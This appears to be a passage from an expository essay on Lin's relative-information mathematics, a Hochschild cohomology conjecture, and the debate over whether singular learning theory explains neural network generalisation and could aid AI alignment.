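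The comparison with derivatives also had a precedent in work on Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a single distribution as the average of −log p. Bradley (2021), in *Entropy as a Topological Operad Derivation*, studied what happens when one distribution replaces an outcome of another. Suppose we roll a fair die and, if it shows 3, also toss a fair coin. The entropy of the combined experiment is the entropy of the die plus one sixth of the entropy of the coin. Bradley showed that this is a version of the product rule, and that for every operation obeying the rule, there is a point at which it gives a constant multiple of entropy. Spivak (2022), in *Polynomial Functors and Shannon Entropy*, also obtained entropy from functors that respect both addition and multiplication.

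Lin's own contribution is to keep the total weight alongside the relative information. A single functor into the dual numbers then expresses all the rules for any finite weights. This reorganises known facts about probability without adding new ones, but it shows which operations a generalisation would have to preserve.

### The cohomology conjecture

On the last slide of Part II, Lin goes further and conjectures that relative information is "a cocycle in the Hochschild cohomology of A". Here A is an algebra, a system whose elements we can add, multiply and scale. A derivation of A is a linear map δ from A to itself that obeys the product rule, δ(ab) = aδ(b) + δ(a)b.

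Hochschild cohomology studies functions of one or more elements of an algebra. It has an operator that turns a function of one element, δ, into the following function of two:

aδ(b) − δ(ab) + δ(a)b

A cocycle is a function that this operator sends to zero. For a function of one element, this condition is the product rule, so these cocycles are exactly the derivations. The conjecture is therefore that relative information acts as a derivation on A.

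Lin states on an early slide, without calling it a conjecture, that the derivations of A "are generated by relative information!" This claim is stronger than the conjecture because it would make relative information the source of every derivation, whereas under the conjecture it is only one of the derivations. Lin proves neither claim in the slides.

A itself also poses a difficulty. Lin builds it from a single substitution f, and its elements are the functors from f to the dual numbers that obey the localisation rule. Such a functor assigns one number a to both contexts and one number b to f, so it is a dual number a + bε. (If the model and the truth agree on f, b is zero.) With the obvious multiplication, every derivation of A is a multiple of the map that sends a + bε to bε. So there is a single generator, as the early slide claims, but it doesn't depend on the probabilities and contains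 no logarithm. A conjecture that is really about relative information would presumably have to involve many substitutions at once. Lin doesn't explain in the slides how to do this, or how a functor on P becomes a map from A to itself.

In a different theory, the corresponding statement was already known. In 2015, Baudot and Bennequin, in *The homological nature of entropy*, introduced information cohomology, in which the product of two random variables X and Y is the pair XY. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) give its condition for a cocycle m, which in simplified notation is

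m(XY) = m(X) + X·m(Y),

where X· means conditioning on X. For entropy, this is the chain rule. The uncertainty about X and Y together is the uncertainty about X plus what remains about Y once X is known. Entropy is essentially the only cocycle of this kind for a single distribution. According to *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Baudot and Bennequin also showed that relative information, which compares two distributions, defines a class in their theory. Lin's proposal differs in the equation it starts from, since a Hochschild cocycle obeys the product rule.

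### After the summit

Lin proved the functor theorem but not the conjecture. Lin presented the theorem, joint work with Hillar, at San Francisco State University in October 2023, in the talk *Relative Information and the Dual Numbers* (Lin, 2023). It states that sending each refinement of outcomes to its dual number preserves composition, addition and multiplication. The proof is a short calculation for each of the chain, sum and product rules. Cohomology appears only at the end of the talk, among the reasons for studying relative information, and in extra slides on related work.

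A year later, at a UCLA workshop on deep learning, Lin promised to construct relative information from functors "up to a scalar multiple" (*Singular Learning, Relative Information and the Dual Numbers*, 2024). He left the relation to information cohomology and to Bradley's derivations for the end, "if time permits". In January 2025, at the Joint Mathematics Meetings, he extended the theorem from finite sets to finite measures on general spaces, which brings in continuous data. His slides for that talk don't restate the conjecture, and they mention Hochschild cohomology only in the title of another researcher's talk, in a list of related work. Lin's list of posts, which runs to October 2025, has nothing later on the subject, so the conjecture seems to have remained unproved, and Lin had stopped presenting it.

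*Cohomological Aspects of Entanglement Entropy* (2026) describes the quantum version of Shannon entropy as a Hochschild cocycle. The algebra consists of a quantum system's observable quantities, and the entropy is that of a single state, so the paper doesn't settle a conjecture about comparing a model with the truth.

### From the algebra back to level sets

The closing slide lists the conjecture and three open questions. The first is what the higher-order cocycles are, meaning those that take two or more elements. Information cohomology has the same problem, and researchers there are looking for higher cocycles that differ from the familiar measures of how several variables interact, according to *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022). The second is whether the construction extends to other kinds of information categories. The third is whether the general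 setting has state densities, partition functions and zeta functions, which Lin would need to return to SLT.

The categorical construction lacks some of what these require. It compares one model with one truth, while a state density describes a family of models with a prior over their parameters. We could get a family by taking one functor for each parameter setting w, and for ordinary probabilities this would give K(w). But in SLT we also need to know which parameters have K(w) below a small number t. If relative information takes values in a system without an order, "below t" has no meaning, so we can't define the volume of nearly correct parameters.

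Zeta functions may be easier to generalise, since number theorists already have versions for geometric objects. In the 2020 post, Lin follows the mathematician Matilde Marcolli and starts from a zeta function that encodes how many points a geometric object has over various finite number systems. Lin turns its terms into a probability distribution and then calculates relative information. SLT goes in the opposite direction, from relative information to a zeta function, and neither the post nor the summit slides show how to do that outside statistics. In January 2025, Lin was still asking how to generalise relative information to "non-statistical settings".

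## Does the geometry of Bayesian learning explain neural networks, and how was the case received?

Lin's two projects take relative information into new settings. The summit's organisers had a more immediate interest, which was what it could reveal about ordinary trained networks. The argument from geometry to alignment needs five claims:

1. Neural networks are singular models.
2. The singularities of K(w) determine how well a Bayesian learner generalises.
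3. Networks trained by gradient descent behave enough like Bayesian learners.
4. The geometry of K(w) therefore shows what a network learns, and when.
5. Knowing this helps to align AI systems.

Lin doesn't set out the argument in this form, but most of it appears in pieces. He lists deep neural networks among the models that SLT covers in his announcement of the summit, and explains there that resolving singularities gives a learning algorithm's generalisation error. Both points come from Watanabe. Lin describes the link to training only as a "hope". The organisers' call, *Singularities against the Singularity*, is more specific and proposes tools for detecting phase transitions, which are sudden changes during training. Lin doesn't argue in the announcement or the slides that gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning, although the last two claims depend on that resemblance.

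He argues that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system, and how that knowledge forms, seems "robustly useful" for alignment. He says this "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but he expects that significant progress will probably need radical breakthroughs in such understanding.

### Which functions does the geometry favour?

The first two claims are well supported. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) gives a simple reason why networks are singular. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without affecting the output. By Watanabe's theorem, a Bayesian learner's expected error depends on λ rather than on the number of weights, so a very large model need not overfit. But large networks can fit even random labels, as Levine notes, and it is still puzzling that they find good solutions on real data when so many bad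 ones are available.

Joar Skalse, who attended the summit, argued in *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023) that SLT does not solve this puzzle. A low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function, because it depends on how the parameters encode functions. Skalse's example has fifteen parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions f = 1 and f = x⁴ both fit the single data point (1, 1), and the constant is intuitively the better guess. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, so the learner is biased towards needless complexity.

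The example doesn't quite work as stated. With one data point at x = 1, only the sum of the five coefficients matters, and because θ₁ enters that sum on its own, every exact fit has λ = 1/2. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2 whichever function is true, so λ is 5/2 for both the constant and x⁴. Only the multiplicity differs, at 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴, which favours x⁴ through the much smaller log log n term.

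A better example is the two-parameter model f(x) = vx⁴ + u³. If the true function is x⁴, u has to be near 0, where u³ is very flat, and λ is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, u has to be near 1, where u³ is not flat, and λ is 1. A Bayesian learner with this model therefore has a lower expected error when the true function is x⁴ than when it is 1.

In real networks, by contrast, the simpler truth may well have the lower coefficient. One example is the one-neuron network f(x) = a·tanh(bx). If the truth is zero, either weight can vanish, as in the chained model, and λ is 1/2. If the truth is tanh(x), the data fix both weights up to a shared change of sign, and λ is 1. One commenter on Skalse's post argued more generally that a network with more neurons than the truth requires has spare weights, which lower λ. This argument assumes that small networks describe the world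 well. Skalse asked whether this was just assuming that the bias of neural networks matches our expectations about the world.

Daniel Murfet, one of the summit's speakers, conceded much of the criticism. He thought that SLT came close to explaining how very large models can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the complaint. Murfet still saw some progress, because for a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior, Watanabe's results give an average loss on new data of about

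L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the best achievable loss and ν, the singular fluctuation, is another number that depends on the model and the data. The puzzle then becomes why all three numbers are low for networks trained on natural data. Murfet did not know the answer. He had met people "at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere" who believed that SLT had already settled the matter, and he accepted that some introductory writing had encouraged this.

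Skalse also complained that SLT leaves out the map from parameters to functions. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ depends on this map. Both points have merit. The value of λ does depend on the map, but Watanabe's theorem holds for a vast range of maps, so it can't distinguish neural networks from other models. Doing that requires calculating or measuring λ for actual networks.

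### Does the approximation hold for large networks?

The theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Skalse considered this the less interesting case, because classical theory already guarantees that well-behaved learners generalise when data are unlimited. Murfet replied that experiments have to show whether the approximation works at realistic sizes, and that in small models it had worked surprisingly well with relatively little data. He left open whether this would carry over to large language models.

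Skalse also raised an objection about smoothness. If the loss is min(|x|, |y|), the best parameters again form two crossing lines. But on the unit square, the area where the loss is below t is 2t − t², without the logarithm that appears in the chained model, so the posterior doesn't concentrate at the crossing. Many networks use the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, so their losses aren't analytic either. Skalse granted that smooth functions can approximate ReLU, but doubted that this was enough once the amount of data also goes to infinity.

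By October 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob had taken the finite-data objection much further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Vaintrob accepts the theorem but raises two problems with applying it to neural networks. They have so many parameters that the error in the approximation can be enormous, perhaps exponential in some power of the parameter count. The theorem also relies on an exact singularity, which a small imperfection in how the network represents the truth can destroy.

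The chained model shows how this can happen. Suppose some imperfection adds δ(x² + y²) to K, where δ is one millionth. The two lines of perfect parameters disappear, leaving only the origin, and the theorem's λ jumps from 1/2 to 1. But when the number of data points, n, is far below a million, the free energy still behaves as if λ were 1/2, and it follows the law for λ = 1 only when n is far above 10¹². In this case the idealised singular model is more useful at any realistic n, even though the theorem applied to the true K gives a different answer. Vaintrob asks how often a real network has an idealised model that works this well.

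He gives two examples where he thinks none does. One is the approximation of a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. An SLT calculation would treat the matrix's weaker components as zero and its stronger ones as clearly separate from them. But in real networks, the strength of the i-th component falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the thousandth component still has about 6% of the strength of the first, so there is no natural cutoff between strong and weak components. According to Vaintrob, the SLT calculation even gives the wrong power law for the free energy.

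The other example is a network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. Mean-field theory, a different approximation, gives the leading term of the free energy as a contribution from each neuron. This contribution depends on the distribution of the neuron's weights, not on any singularity. Experiments confirmed the prediction.

Vaintrob only sketches the matrix calculation, so the first example is hard to check. But together the two examples show that we can't infer how a large network behaves from the fact that the theorem is correct. Vaintrob still values much of the experimental work under the name of SLT. He thinks that it measures real thermodynamic quantities, such as how the loss changes with temperature, and that these remain meaningful even where the approximation fails.

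### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Even a perfect theory of Bayesian learning would leave the third claim open. Exact Bayesian inference requires far too much computation for large networks, so engineers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss. Skalse, unusually for a critic, didn't consider this a serious problem, because experiments suggest that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling find similar solutions. Murfet thought the two methods probably differed more than Skalse believed. Another commenter pointed to networks that memorise a modular addition table when a solution that generalises is available. Skalse answered that memorising solutions also have some posterior probability, so they should sometimes appear. To decide between them, someone would have to compare how often each solution appears with its posterior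 probability.

The gap matters most for the claim about when networks learn things. A Bayesian posterior can shift suddenly from one region of parameter space to another as data accumulate. Suppose one region has a loss that is worse by 0.001 per data point, but a learning coefficient that is lower by 5. After n data points, its disadvantage is roughly 0.001n and its advantage roughly 5 log n. These balance at about 55,000 data points, after which the posterior shifts to the more accurate and more complex region. This phase transition occurs as the amount of data grows. In an ordinary training run, the dataset is fixed and the weights change with the number of steps, so it isn't clear that sudden changes during training are the same phenomenon.

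Levine calls the relation between the two a "central open question" and proposes studying it in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. Gradient descent has an exact solution here for suitable starting weights. With two matrices, the learned strength a of a component whose true strength is s obeys

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Each component stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to its true strength, with stronger components going first. The training loss falls in steps, and between steps the network sits near a saddle point. But the definition of a local learning coefficient assumes a minimum. At a saddle there are directions in which the loss keeps falling, so the volume of parameters that do at least as well doesn't shrink to zero. Before anyone can show that the Bayesian geometry follows these stages, they need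 a suitable quantity to measure at the saddles. Levine leaves both tasks as an open problem.

### What researchers have measured since the summit

Most of the experiments use the local learning coefficient, which Lau and colleagues proposed in 2023. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains, the coefficient applies the volume law to the neighbourhood of one trained solution, so researchers don't need to know the best parameters overall. To estimate it, they start at the trained weights and run gradient descent with added noise to sample nearby parameters, favouring those with low loss. At the right noise level, the total loss over n data points exceeds its minimum by about λ log n on average. With 10,000 data points and an average excess of 46, for example, the estimate is 46/9.2, or about 5.

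In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues used this kind of measurement to study how small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learn to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This ability is called in-context learning. According to a summary by Carroll, a co-author, they found that it emerges in separate stages visible in the local geometry of the loss.

The largest test so far dates from April 2026. Levine reports that Murfet and colleagues applied related estimators to Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and found tens of thousands of candidate structures. This shows that the methods can run on a network far too large to analyse by hand. But the count doesn't show how many of these candidates the model uses. Levine also describes the evidence that the methods can track stages of training as preliminary and mostly from small networks.

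*Patterning* (2026) tries to use the theory to control training. It targets the local learning coefficient, which determines the algorithm a network learns when several have the same loss. The paper uses susceptibilities, which measure how a network's structure responds to changes in its data, to choose the training data. If this works reliably, it will be better evidence for SLT than finding a jump in the coefficient after the fact, because the theory would have to predict the effect of an intervention.

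All these results depend on estimates that are hard to check. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) points out that deriving a learning coefficient usually takes a separate mathematical analysis for each model, and a simpler formula for non-singular points can be far from the known value. Without known values, it is difficult to tell whether a sampler has run for long enough, according to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026). Its algorithm finds the exact local coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, so researchers can test their samplers on small cases, but the networks they care about have millions or billions of parameters. If Vaintrob is right, an estimate from a large network may be informative even if it is not close to the learning coefficient that Watanabe defined.

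### Would the geometry help with alignment?

All the zeros of K give the same predictions on data like the training data. If the theory predicts that learning favors one zero over another, the difference can therefore affect only how a network computes its answers and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Alignment researchers worry about both because ordinary tests don't reveal them. In one well-known experiment that Levine describes, experimenters trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right, which had worked as well as seeking the coin during training.

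In principle, SLT could help predict which of the two an agent will learn, by comparing their learning coefficients. But the solution with the lower coefficient isn't necessarily the intended one, and "go right" may well be the simpler rule. Watanabe's error formula also applies only when new data come from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee after the coin has moved.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, makes a broader case by comparing AI with the steam engine, which people used long before they had the science to prevent disasters. He wants SLT to provide that science for AI by relating a model's data to its internal structure and behaviour. This is close to Lin's 2023 argument and has the same caveat, that a developer who could see a harmful structure forming would still have to recognise it as harmful and know how to change the training.

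### What followed the summit, and where Lin went next

No published response to Lin's talk is known, and the only known pages about it are Lin's own and notices of the event. Skalse, Murfet and Vaintrob were debating SLT in general. Later work has made more use of Lin's earlier mathematics. The 2026 paper on exact computation cites his thesis for a method of finding local learning coefficients from the exponents in a polynomial.

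The summit led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability, which the organisers published in July 2023. It aims to understand a network by finding and classifying the phase transitions in its training. The organisers conjectured that most of these are phase transitions in the sense of SLT, and planned to test this. In October, they announced Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to the agenda and to SLT, with an initial grant of $142,000. Timaeus acknowledged that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions were in training, or whether they were a good target for alignment work. The agenda builds on Watanabe's free energy formula and earlier studies of circuits in networks, but not on Lin's learning rule for networks with memory or his algebra of information.

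Lin's own work on AI safety went in another direction, toward program synthesis. He had listed it as a third project on his summit slides, with the description "inference with alignment", and dated his interest in it to 2017. In his talk *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (May 2024), he called formal verification "our best bet" for protecting society's systems from attack. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Lin explains in *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (2024) that it has historically been too expensive for most software, but he thought that AI could make it widespread within years.

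He then co-wrote *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether AI models can write programs and prove them correct, given only a formal specification. The success rate was 27% in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, according to *Provably Safe AI*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

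This approach avoids most of the difficulties with the argument from geometry. A proof checker needs only the program, the specification and the proof, so it doesn't matter how the network that wrote them learned, or whether it resembles a Bayesian learner. But people still have to specify what they want, and a program can satisfy its specification while doing something nobody intended.
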